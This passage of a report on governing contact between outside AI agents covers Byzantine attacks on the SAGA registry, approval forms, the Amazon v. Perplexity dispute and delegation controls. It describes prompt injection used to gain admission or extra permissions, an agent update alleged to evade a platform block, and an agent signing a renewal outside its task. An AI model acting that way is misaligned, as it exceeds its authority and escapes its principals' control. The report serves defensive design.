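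SAGA would need changes before the manufacturer and its suppliers could rely on it. Every agent has to be directly reachable at a public internet address, which many companies avoid. The design also has only one Provider, and Syros and colleagues leave the rules for connecting several to later work, so the manufacturer and its suppliers would have to agree on who runs the Provider.

That choice matters because SAGA assumes the Provider follows the protocol. The Provider may be curious and can see which agents contact which others, but it must apply the contact policies correctly.

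### When the Provider is dishonest

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), which shares two authors with SAGA, drops that assumption. A Byzantine component may break the protocol in any way, for instance by giving false answers or ignoring some requests. An employee of the cloud company, or an intruder who shares its machines, could make part of a Provider Byzantine.

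Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks of this kind. Five blocked permitted contact and four allowed forbidden contact. Two kept people from joining the system, two interfered with owners' control of their agents, and two stole private data. In the remaining attack, the Provider skipped the check that a new owner was a real person.

Several of these would bypass the default refusal without alerting the operator. In one, the part of the Provider that makes access decisions approved a caller regardless of the policy. In another, the database returned a false policy that admitted everyone. An owner who tried to withdraw an agent could receive a confirmation even though nothing had changed. The Provider could also give a malicious agent all of a victim's one-time keys at once, so the agent would not need to return for more.

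The most thorough remedy that Laws and colleagues propose is SAGA-BFT, in which copies of the Provider on several machines must agree on each operation. Byzantine agreement needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones, compared with 2f + 1 for ordinary replication, because the faulty machines may also give false answers. Tolerating one dishonest machine therefore takes four machines instead of three. SAGA-BFT prevents false decisions and lost requests as long as no more than f machines are dishonest, but a dishonest machine can still leak the data it holds.

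SAGA-MON and SAGA-AUD are designed to detect attacks rather than prevent them. In SAGA-MON, the cloud operator compares the requests sent to the Provider with the resulting changes in the database, and checks each access decision against the policy. In SAGA-AUD, owners send test requests with known correct answers. For example, an owner might register two agents whose policies forbid contact, then check whether the Provider connects them. SAGA-HYB divides the registry and uses Byzantine agreement for the most sensitive agents and lower-overhead protection for the others.

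| Design | Throughput compared with SAGA | Time added to a task |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA with an honest Provider | 100% | 0.32 s |
| SAGA-MON | about 95% | about 0.33 s |
| SAGA-AUD | about 85% | about 0.34 s |
| SAGA-BFT | about 1% | 2.45 s |
| SAGA-HYB, with one part in ten using Byzantine agreement | depends on the mix | 0.63 s on average |

The throughput figures are for the most common kind of request, and the times come from a simulated deployment across three continents. In the meeting task, the model took 8.3 seconds, so SAGA-BFT accounted for about a fifth of the total. That share will grow if models become faster. The performance tests replicated only the database. The full design would also replicate the software that makes decisions, which would probably add more overhead. Under SAGA-HYB, contacts with the most sensitive agents still take the longer time, which the average does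 not show.

For the detection methods, the delay before someone notices an attack matters more than throughput. If each of m tests per cycle detects an attack with probability a, and a cycle lasts d seconds, the expected time to detection is

d / (1 − (1 − a)^m)

In the experiment, the Provider misbehaved on 30% of requests, a cycle lasted 15 seconds, and three of the four tests could detect the attacks used. The expected time is therefore 15 / (1 − 0.7³), or about 23 seconds. If the Provider misbehaved on only 1% of requests, it would be 15 / (1 − 0.99³), or more than eight minutes.

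These estimates assume that the Provider attacks at random. A more careful attacker would admit one malicious agent to one victim and treat everyone else correctly. The manufacturer's test agents could probe the Provider indefinitely without finding anything. SAGA-MON handles this case better because it checks every decision. In the experiment, it detected all the injected attacks after a short delay. But it needs accurate logs and an honest person to run it, which is a problem if the cloud operator is the dishonest party.

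An operator can add a simpler safeguard by keeping its own copy of the allowlist and checking each caller against it before issuing a token. In SAGA, the receiving agent already verifies the caller's name before issuing a token. The added check would block an unlisted agent even if the Provider falsely approved it. This works only if the names are genuine, so someone other than the Provider should issue the certificates. SAGA's design uses an outside certificate authority, but the version that Syros and colleagues tested ran the authority as part of the Provider. An intruder who controlled that entire Provider might also have been able to forge an approved agent's identity.

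## What an approval is and who may give it

An approval is a recorded act by which an authorised person permits an admission. An allowlist entry is at best a sign that someone performed that act. The gateway in front of the manufacturer's purchasing agent can check whether the bearing supplier's sales agent is on the allowlist, but not who added it or why, so it would admit the sales agent even if a trainee had added the entry by mistake.

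### The parts of an approval

A complete approval has six parts. For the sales agent, the manufacturer might fill them in as follows.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Who approves | The head of purchasing, who is responsible for the purchasing agent |
| Which outside party | The bearing supplier's sales agent, identified by its certificate |
| Which internal agents and tasks | The purchasing agent only, for quotations and delivery dates |
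| On what evidence | A signed supply contract and a call to the supplier's known telephone number |
| Until when | 31 March |
| Where recorded | The manufacturer's register of approvals, which the gateway reads |

The gateway needs only some of these to let a message through. The approver's name and the evidence matter later, when someone must renew the approval or explain it after an accident. If a reviewer can see that the approval rested on a supply contract ending in January, they know to withdraw the approval then. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, advises companies to keep enough evidence to determine who authorised consequential work, which agent did it and what changed. That would identify the approver but not their reasons, which are also worth recording.

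The limit on tasks is the hardest part to enforce. According to AGNTCY, an A2A request has no field naming the skill that the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the text. A gateway can therefore enforce "the purchasing agent only", but it cannot reliably enforce "quotations only". AGNTCY sketches an extension in which the caller declares the operation it will request. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, since otherwise the sales agent could widen its own by declaring more. Nobody has registered such an extension. Meanwhile, the manufacturer could have a separate agent handle quotations at its own address, which would let the gateway enforce the limit by address.

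An approval also won't cover everything. When an A2A agent pauses a task to obtain a credential, the protocol's current draft forbids the agent to assume that the credential covers later messages on the same task, unless the agent's builder, the credential's issuer or an extension allows it. An operator that refuses by default should likewise keep refusing whatever its approvals don't mention.

### Wildcards, unchanged defaults, clicks and approving agents

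A wildcard rule that admits every agent from the supplier's domain has an approver and a record, but it names a company instead of an agent. It can still be an approval if the head of purchasing meant to trust the supplier's choice of agents and has a contract that makes the supplier responsible for them. The same rule for a public email provider is worthless because anyone can open an account there. A rule that is just an asterisk removes default refusal by admitting every agent from any domain.

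An unchanged default setting is weaker evidence of approval. Microsoft gives each new agent in Teams, its workplace chat service, the same default policies as a new human user. If Microsoft's default lets staff start chats with people at other companies, a new purchasing agent can do so from its first day. The administrator may have chosen that default for people before the company had any agents, in which case nobody has approved the agent's outside contacts. An administrator who reviews the default with agents in mind and records a decision to keep it has approved those contacts. Microsoft advises administrators to do such a review.

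A click on a prompt is an approval only if the person who clicked had the authority to approve and saw enough to judge the request. If the buyer has no authority to admit outside agents, the buyer's click is only a request. AGNTCY's approval prompt names the two parties and the tool, and it waits only a short time for an answer. OpenAI wants reviewers of consequential actions to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, "not merely the name of a familiar service". The head of purchasing could judge a request much more easily if the prompt stated that the supplier wants the manufacturer's stock levels every morning than if it stated only that the sales agent wants to use a messaging tool.

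An approval issued by another agent doesn't meet the definition, because no authorised person has acted. Software can still apply a person's approval. Suppose the head of purchasing writes a rule that admits any supplier with a current contract and a valid certificate. A program that checks those two facts carries out the head's decision. If a language model reads each application and judges whether the supplier seems trustworthy, nobody has approved the supplier, because the head approved only the use of the model's judgement. The applicant also writes much of what the model reads, so it can try to get admitted through prompt injection.

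OpenAI sees a role for "guardian agents" that quickly evaluate and authorise access. But it warns that advisory checks, such as a review model, should never be the only protection against effects that must not occur automatically. A sensible compromise would let the model reject applications and prepare the rest for a person to decide, but not admit any agent itself.

### Existing forms of approval

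Organisations formally approved outside connections long before AI agents existed. Control CA-3 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to approve and manage each exchange of information between computer systems through a suitable agreement. The agreement documents the interface, the security and privacy requirements, each side's responsibilities and the sensitivity of the information, and the organisation reviews it at intervals it sets. A companion guide, SP 800-47, covers an exchange from planning to discontinuation. This form of approval requires the most evidence, which would be excessive for a single quotation. It also applies to a link between two systems, so the manufacturer would have to add a list of the agents that may use the link.

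Microsoft's policies apply to the internal agent. An administrator can decide whether a particular agent may start chats with external users, join other organisations' meetings or invite guests to shared channels. The settings Microsoft highlights control kinds of contact and include no task, evidence or end date. An administrator who turns on external chat so that the purchasing agent can talk to one supplier may therefore have permitted much more.

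OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, uses a procedure called pairing. When an unknown sender writes to an agent directly, the program withholds the message from the agent and replies with a short code. Once the agent's owner approves the code, the program adds the sender to a local allowlist. The code expires after an hour, but the allowlist entry stays until the owner removes it.

Pairing is quick and refuses senders by default, but how well it identifies a sender depends on how the owner learns the code. If the supplier's account manager reads the code out over the phone, the owner can connect the messaging account with a known person. If the owner approves the code from a list of waiting requests, the approval shows only that someone sent a message. The approval also isn't limited to a particular task, so an approved sender can write to the agent about anything.

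The most exact form of approval is still only a proposal. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) describes a signed grant between two organisations. The grant names the organisations giving and receiving it, a template for creating agents, the permissions those agents may have, how long the grant lasts and how many agents may run at once. The owner at the granting organisation and a separate policy authority both sign it. Each organisation keeps its own audit records, so neither depends on the other's systems to find out what happened. If the software can't complete a check, for instance because the registry is unreachable, it must refuse.

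The grant lets one organisation create agents from a template that another organisation owns, which is slightly different from allowing contact. The bearing supplier could start an agent from the manufacturer's template, with permissions no wider than the template allows. The format would work for ordinary contact with small changes, but it has no field for the approver's evidence. The document is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 1 March 2027. The three implementations it lists all come from the same online account, so independent developers have yet to test it.

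| | NIST CA-3 | Microsoft Teams policies | OpenClaw pairing | Trujillo's grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The organisation, through an agreement | An administrator | The agent's owner | The owner and a policy authority |
| Outside party | Another system | External users and organisations | One sender | One organisation |
| What it permits | Exchange over a documented interface | Kinds of contact | Direct messages | Agents from one template, with listed permissions |
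| Evidence | Documented requirements and responsibilities | None highlighted | A code | Signatures and automated checks |
| End date | Periodic review | None highlighted | None for an approved sender | Required |

The manufacturer could combine two of these forms by negotiating one NIST-style agreement with each supplier, then issuing a short signed grant for each of that supplier's agents. It would do the slow work of collecting evidence once per supplier, and each agent would still have its own limits.

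### Permission to make contact and authority to commit

An approval for the sales agent to send quotations doesn't authorise the purchasing agent to accept one. In a similar example from OpenAI, a company's invoice-processing agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. The renewal may pass every technical check, with the vendor on the permitted list and the price within the payment limit. But renewal means signing a contract, which has legal consequences and was never part of the agent's task, and nobody has authorised the company to enter the agreement.

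An employee in the same position would probably recognise renewal as a new commitment and ask before going ahead. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewal. An agent may infer that renewal serves its task and go ahead without asking. OpenAI therefore recommends an approval boundary that is independent of the agent. The manufacturer would need one approval for contact with the supplier and another for any order, and different people might give them.

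This also helps decide who may approve contact. The buyer wants bearings by Friday and has a reason to approve quickly. The security team will get the blame for a leak but not for a late delivery, so it has a reason to refuse. The best candidate is the person responsible for the internal agent, who has some reason to avoid both leaks and delays. For the purchasing agent, that is the head of purchasing, who should not approve contact with the payroll agent.

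There should be limits on what even the right person can approve. In Trujillo's draft, a certificate sets the most that a given type of agent may do, and day-to-day policies can grant permissions only within that limit. Software must refuse a policy that exceeds the limit, however many valid signatures it carries. The security team could set such a limit for each of the manufacturer's agents and leave individual approvals to the managers, so that a second person would not have to examine every request.

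### Amazon v. Perplexity

Inside one company, the head of purchasing can overrule the buyer, but when the parties are independent, it is harder to decide whose permission counts. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over a shopping agent that had its users' permission but not Amazon's.

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and it repeated this afterwards. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August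 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to evade it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the text that could have let Amazon recognise the agent.

In March 2026 a district judge in California granted a preliminary injunction that would have barred the Assistant from the store while the case continued. She relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, set the injunction aside. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the user is the person who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send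 instructions but never connect directly to Amazon's.

Since Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers, the court did not need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised or whose permission it required. But Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that the same court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have shared their login details. Smith distinguishes that case partly because the court assumed access in it without discussing the question. The August ruling therefore doesn't establish that a user's permission outranks a platform's refusal.

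Perplexity compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without making Apple a visitor to the store. It also says that people may choose their own assistant. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360, it said Comet keeps users' login details only on their devices. Perplexity also suspects Amazon of a commercial motive. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes its complaint that agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising Amazon shows shoppers.

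Amazon replies that a browser displays pages, while the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. Amazon (2025) also raised security in a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, citing reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and accusing Perplexity of hiding the agent from Amazon's efforts to manage the risk. More generally, Amazon holds that services which buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon compares this to the relationship between food delivery apps and restaurants.

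The appeals court was not impressed by the security evidence. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The demand that agents identify themselves is more convincing, because a business can't apply any rule about agents if it can't tell which visitors are agents. The Safari comparison supports Perplexity's position on who is making the request, but it doesn't show that Amazon has to serve every request a customer makes, since Safari users have no right to access every website either.

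Smith also limits the ruling to the evidence before the court and notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has also turned to contract law. Later that month it blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers had accepted. It also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that, Constantin reports, relies more on contract than on hacking law.

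Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, issued no later than 1 December, the judge cut part of the suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, without deciding whether those claims are correct (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

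The most defensible rule for an operator is that each party can give permission only for what it controls. A shopper can let an agent use the shopper's money and account details, and Amazon can decide on what terms its site serves visitors. The agent needs permission from both to contact the site on the shopper's behalf. Likewise, a buyer who invites the sales agent hasn't admitted it on the manufacturer's behalf, and the manufacturer's approval wouldn't oblige its cloud company to carry the traffic. The August ruling also gives an American operator good reason to enforce its refusals with software and written terms rather than rely on hacking law.

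The drawback of this rule is that it gives every large platform a veto. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025 and may profit from excluding others. The appeals court gave weight to this kind of concern when it found that an injunction would impair consumer choice. A manufacturer that keeps outside agents away from its purchasing agent does the public very little harm. But when a store that serves much of the public excludes them, its customers lose something too, and a legislature or court might reasonably require the store to justify the refusal.

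### How approvals fail

An applicant can deceive the approver, a threat that Syros and colleagues say remains under SAGA, their system of contact policies and access tokens. Signatures are little help against deception. In Trujillo's grant, the second signature protects against a stolen key or a dishonest official, but a deceived owner signs willingly, and the automated checks cover permissions and conflicts, not the applicant's honesty. Evidence that the applicant didn't supply is more useful. At a conference covered by MeriTalk (2026), Dan Carroll of Dell advised calling back on a known number, because a familiar face on a video call may no longer prove who someone is.

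Approvers may also get more requests than they can check. Suppose the head of purchasing gets 40 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes. If the head can spare only half an hour a day, each request gets 45 seconds.

Studies of older software have measured how people treat such prompts. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of those surveyed online could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. People heed some warnings, and the design of a prompt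 seems to matter a great deal. Neither study tested professionals who approve AI agents, and inattention can have causes other than fatigue, so the figures show a danger but don't measure how large it is for agent approvals.

A shortage of information makes the other two problems worse. AGNTCY argues that an approver needs to know both the objective they set and the specific action the agent requests, since neither is enough to judge by alone. But only the action can become an enforceable limit, because the objective is ordinary prose and no later program can check a request against it. An approver who accepts a delivery-date query "to get the bearings by Friday" has therefore approved the query, whatever the answer is later used for.

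US officials disagree about how closely people can oversee agents. At the same conference, on 21 October 2026, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would have agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

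They were discussing agents' work in general. Rojas's objection is weaker for admission, because an operator can approve a supplier once and let many messages follow. The operator then needs far fewer human decisions than an agency that reviews every action. The objection is stronger if each new task or agent needs its own approval. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed tools. A buyer who waits three days for an approval may give the job to a personal agent on a laptop.

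### What vetting can achieve

Suppose 1,000 outside agents apply for admission and 20 of them (2%) are hostile. The approver rejects 90% of the hostile agents and accepts 95% of the rest, so 2 hostile agents and 931 harmless ones get in. The hostile share falls from 2% of applicants to about 0.2% of those admitted (2 of 933).

In general, if h is the hostile share of applicants, r the fraction of hostile applicants that vetting rejects and a the fraction of harmless ones that it accepts, the hostile share of those admitted is

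s = h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)a]

The chance of at least one hostile agent among n admitted agents is 1 − (1 − s)^n, if the cases are independent. With 100 admitted agents and the figures above, that is about 19%. The table uses a = 95% wherever there is vetting.

| Hostile applicants rejected | Hostile share of those admitted | At least one among 10 | At least one among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
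| No vetting | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 10% | 66% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

Good vetting helps, but an operator that admits 100 agents still has to plan for a hostile one. A tired approver who catches only half of the hostile applicants loses most of the benefit. With ten admitted agents, vetting that catches 90% of hostile applicants leaves a risk of about 2% that at least one admitted agent is hostile, which is a good reason to ask whether the company needs each contact.

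The approver turns away 49 harmless agents along with 18 hostile ones, so nearly three in four rejections are mistakes. Some of those 49 might have offered cheaper bearings.

All these inputs are invented, and real cases are unlikely to be independent. If one attacker controls several applicants and all tell the same convincing story, the approver may admit all of them or none. For the same average error rate, this correlation makes it less likely that any hostile agent gets in, but more likely that several do. Attackers can also reapply, and a 10% chance of deceiving the approver grows to about 65% over ten independent attempts. The manufacturer should record its refusals as well as its approvals, and check whether a new applicant is an earlier one under another name.

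## How far and how long an approval reaches

Suppose the head of purchasing has approved the bearing supplier's sales agent for quotations and delivery dates until 31 March. The supplier has no lorries, so its sales agent delegates the delivery to a haulage firm's freight agent, which asks the manufacturer's purchasing agent when the loading bay opens. The head of purchasing didn't mention the freight agent in the approval, or specify what happens if the supplier switches the sales agent to a new model in February.

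### Whether an approval carries over

Companies already let approval of a supplier extend, in a limited way, to its subcontractors. A manufacturer that buys bearings doesn't vet the drivers from the supplier's haulage firm, because it holds the supplier responsible for the delivery. The supplier also knows the haulage firm better. Requiring separate approval for every subcontractor's agent would give more work to an approver who may already have too many requests to check.

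A ban on carry-over may not work either. Ellison (1999) describes in *SPKI Certificate Theory* how an internet standards group settled this question for certificates that grant permissions. Some members argued that a holder barred from passing on a permission can still lend out the secret key or relay other people's requests. Likewise, the freight agent could send its question through the sales agent, and the manufacturer would then know less about who was asking.

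The main argument against carry-over is that the head of purchasing relied on a supply contract and a telephone call, and neither is evidence about the haulage firm. The manufacturer also has no contract with that firm to enforce. Ellison gives the example of a government department that lets manufacturers declare software exportable. The department would probably forbid them to pass this power on, because it would want a direct legal agreement with each company that holds it.

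Carry-over also grows quickly. Suppose the manufacturer approves ten partners, each partner brings in ten more, and each of those does the same, with no overlap. After three steps, 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 organisations can reach the manufacturer's agents. Limiting carry-over to one step keeps the number at 10.

| Steps allowed | Organisations with access | Organisations the manufacturer has vetted |
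|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 10 |

If 2% of the 1,100 unvetted organisations had hostile agents, the manufacturer would be exposed to 22 such organisations. Suppliers often share haulage firms, so the true total number of organisations would be lower, but the manufacturer would still have vetted only a small share of them.

The arguments for carry-over justify holding the supplier responsible for what its agent passes on, but not letting the freight agent make contact directly. An operator that refuses by default should therefore require a separate approval for the freight agent, or name it in the supplier's approval. The sales agent could still relay a question under its own name, but the purchasing agent would then read text that an unapproved agent may have written.

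### The confused deputy

Relaying also creates the risk that a program with authority will use it on behalf of someone who has none. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operating system let it write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing records.

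Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which it was using. The programmers first added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so this user, who had none for the billing file, could not have directed the output there.

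Suppose the manufacturer has refused a bearing trader's agent, and the trader asks the sales agent how soon the manufacturer needs its next delivery. The sales agent could then become a confused deputy. It is allowed to ask about delivery dates, so it asks the purchasing agent and passes on the answer. The gateway allows the request because it comes from an approved caller with a valid token. Under Hardy's remedy, the sales agent would have to present the trader's own permission, and the trader has none.

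This remedy depends on keeping the permissions separate. An injected instruction can cause a language model to use the wrong one, so ordinary software outside the model should attach the correct permission to each request.

### Records, depth limits and shrinking authority

Several recent designs keep a record of the whole chain of delegation and narrow the authority at each step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that this is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. It also explains that the record is necessary because a coordinating agent may give a helper only part of the user's task, and the helper may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the helper's software but not the user.

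OAuth Token Exchange, the standard that King and colleagues use at their gateway, lets a token list earlier agents in the chain. But *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the list is only informational and that the standard doesn't define how to validate it. Under another draft, the IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a server ordinarily considers the original user and the most recent agent. In the trader's case, the most recent agent is the approved sales agent, so a gateway that checked nothing else would let the question through even though the trader's agent is on the list.

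*AgentCap* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which software works back from the last agent to the original grant, verifying every signature and confirming that nobody has revoked any link. It repeats the full check each time instead of relying on an earlier result. Even so, it can't detect an agent that was never in the record. If the sales agent presents the trader's question as its own, the chain appears to start with the supplier.

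Confidentiality is a further difficulty, because a supplier may not want its customers to know whom it works with. A June revision of the draft by Prasad and colleagues includes options for disclosing only part of the chain. A manufacturer that refuses unapproved agents would have to reject a request with a partial chain or trust the supplier about the missing names.

A depth limit restricts how many times in succession agents can pass authority on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) writes the limit as K, where K = 0 forbids any onward delegation and K = 1 permits one more step. In the growth example, K = 0 gives 10 organisations and K = 1 gives 110. The standards group that Ellison describes considered a numerical limit but chose a yes or no, partly because nobody could predict the right number. The group also noted that a depth limit doesn't restrict how many others each agent can pass authority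 to. With K = 1, a supplier could still pass its permission to 500 haulage firms.

The third remedy ensures that authority can only shrink as it passes down the chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) expresses this as

S(p_i) = S(p_(i−1)) ⊓ S_role(p_i)

where S(p_i) is what the i-th party in the chain may do and S_role(p_i) is what its role allows. The symbol ⊓ means that an action must be in both. The sales agent may send quotations and ask for delivery dates. If the freight agent's role covers delivery dates and loading-bay hours, it receives only delivery dates, so its question about the loading bay fails. The supplier can't give away a permission it never had. As *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) puts the general rule, an agent that needs broader authority must get a new grant from an independent authority, which here is the manufacturer.

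The same design applies the rule to end dates and budgets. The sales agent's permission ends on 31 March, so the freight agent's must end by then too. If the sales agent has 300 requests left, it can't give 200 to the freight agent and another 200 to a packing firm, because that would total 400. A shared budget also reduces the problem of width, since even 500 haulage firms could make only 300 requests between them. The manufacturer's gateway would have to count the requests, because no single partner sees them all.

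### What existing systems enforce

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker fully controls an agent's model and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority. They consider four adversaries. The first manipulates an agent into misusing authority it legitimately holds, as in the confused-deputy problem. The second steals a token and uses it elsewhere. The third uses prompt injection to obtain permissions that the task doesn't require, and the fourth takes over a sub-agent with too much authority.

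They derive eight requirements from these threats, then judge how far nine existing standards and token designs can meet them. The table shows how many of the nine they rate as directly meeting each requirement.

| Requirement | Standards that directly meet it |
|---|---|
| Trace every agent's authority back to a person's grant | 3 of 9 |
| Let each delegation only narrow authority | 2 of 9 |
| Tie each credential to its holder, so that a stolen copy is useless | 3 of 9 |
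| Issue credentials with short lifetimes | 5 of 9 |
| Replace keys and secrets automatically | 1 of 9 |
| Make revocation reach every checkpoint promptly | 0 of 9 |
| Keep a complete log that reveals tampering | 0 of 9 |
| Decide on access outside the model | 3 of 9 |

No standard meets all eight, and there is no standard way to combine the pieces for agents that delegate to other agents. Operators can issue short-lived credentials with established tools, but withdrawing authority quickly is harder. The authors based these ratings on their reading of the specifications and invite others to check them.

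Dantuluri and Sundi also examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building agents, and the authorisation rules in MCP. They ran a scripted attack on LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, the three toolkits met none of the eight requirements and stopped none of the adversaries. None is presented as an authorisation system, so this mainly shows how much work is left to developers. MCP partly protected against stolen tokens but did not stop the other three adversaries. The paper's two assessments of MCP conflict. In one, MCP has partial support for revocation and key replacement but none for logging, and the other reverses all three ratings.

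Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token at each delegation. It blocked all four adversaries and 11 attacks on its own design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

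The contrast between 1.5 and 8,100 comes largely from the set-up, because one system gives the sub-agent only its task's permissions and the other gives it everything. The experiment didn't use a live model and wasn't integrated with the toolkits. The broker also can't stop a confused deputy whose misuse falls within its delegated task, so the trader's question about delivery dates would get through if the sales agent asked it as its own. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker for others to test.

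### When an approved agent changes

An approved agent can keep its name while its model, instructions, tools or owner change. A stable identifier is convenient when the supplier replaces a key, but it may lead the manufacturer to overlook these more important changes.

A change should void the approval if it removes a reason the approver relied on. Voiding the approval after every change would be impractical, since a supplier might edit its agent's instructions every day. If the head of purchasing approved the sales agent because of a contract with its owner, the approval should end when a rival buys the owner's business. If the approval relied on tests of the agent's behaviour, it should also end when the agent gets a new model, because the tests were on a different system.

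| Change | Effect on the approval | How the operator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| New key, same owner | None after a routine replacement | The new credential |
| New model | Void if the approver relied on tests | A notice from the supplier |
| New instructions | Void if they give the agent a new purpose | A notice, or unusual requests |
| New tool | Review if it can share data or contact other agents | A notice, or sometimes a new skill on the agent card |
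| New owner | Void until someone reviews it | Company records or a notice |

The manufacturer can detect few of these changes on its own. A2A hides an agent's model and tools, and the agent card lists skills rather than tools, so adding a tool may leave the card unchanged. The approval should therefore require the supplier to announce specified changes. An honest supplier would probably do so, but a thief who had taken over the agent would not announce any changes.

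*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) distinguishes a particular generation of an agent from its operator and from the source of its authority, which can make a change to the agent explicit. The manufacturer could then approve one generation and require a new decision for the next. It would still have to rely on the supplier to report when a new generation begins.

An unchanged agent can also start to behave badly. Shi and colleagues discuss reports from December 2025 that an agent on the Doubao AI Phone had caused WeChat and Alipay to freeze users' accounts. The users had asked for tickets, and the agent tapped the screen so fast that the apps flagged it as a bot. The agent had the necessary permission and a harmless goal. Shi and colleagues argue that a fixed permission doesn't adjust when an agent becomes more or less trustworthy as it works. A manufacturer could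 watch for sudden changes in the number or subject of the sales agent's requests, which might reveal a problem even if the manufacturer can't identify the cause.

An approval's end date catches some changes that nobody reports. But King and colleagues recommend that software renew an agent's credentials automatically after 50% to 75% of their lifetime. At each renewal, software can confirm that the agent still has the right key and is still on the allowlist, but not that the contract and other evidence still justify its place there. Renewing a credential should therefore never renew the approval.

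### Expiry, suspension and revocation

King and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a credential can stop working.

| | Expiry | Suspension | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The credential ends on its planned date | The credential stops working temporarily | The credential ends permanently before its planned date |
| Return to use | The agent renews it or gets a new one | An administrator or a policy check restores it | The agent must authenticate again and get a new one |
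| Example | The supply contract ends on 31 March | The sales agent sends odd requests on a Friday night | Someone steals the agent's secret key |

Suspending a credential doesn't extend it. If the manufacturer suspends the sales agent's token for two weeks in March, the token still expires on its original date. The manufacturer can, and needs to, apply the same three measures to its own approvals, because the supplier controls the credentials it issues.

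A suspension may also need to cover agents further down the chain. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. If the sales agent showed signs of hijacking, the manufacturer could restrict both it and the freight agent while investigating, without formally revoking either approval.

Short lifetimes reduce the need for revocation, and King and colleagues allow operators to rely on expiry in routine cases if they keep a way to revoke in an emergency. King and colleagues also recommend tolerating clock differences of about five minutes, so a gateway might accept a five-minute token for ten minutes.

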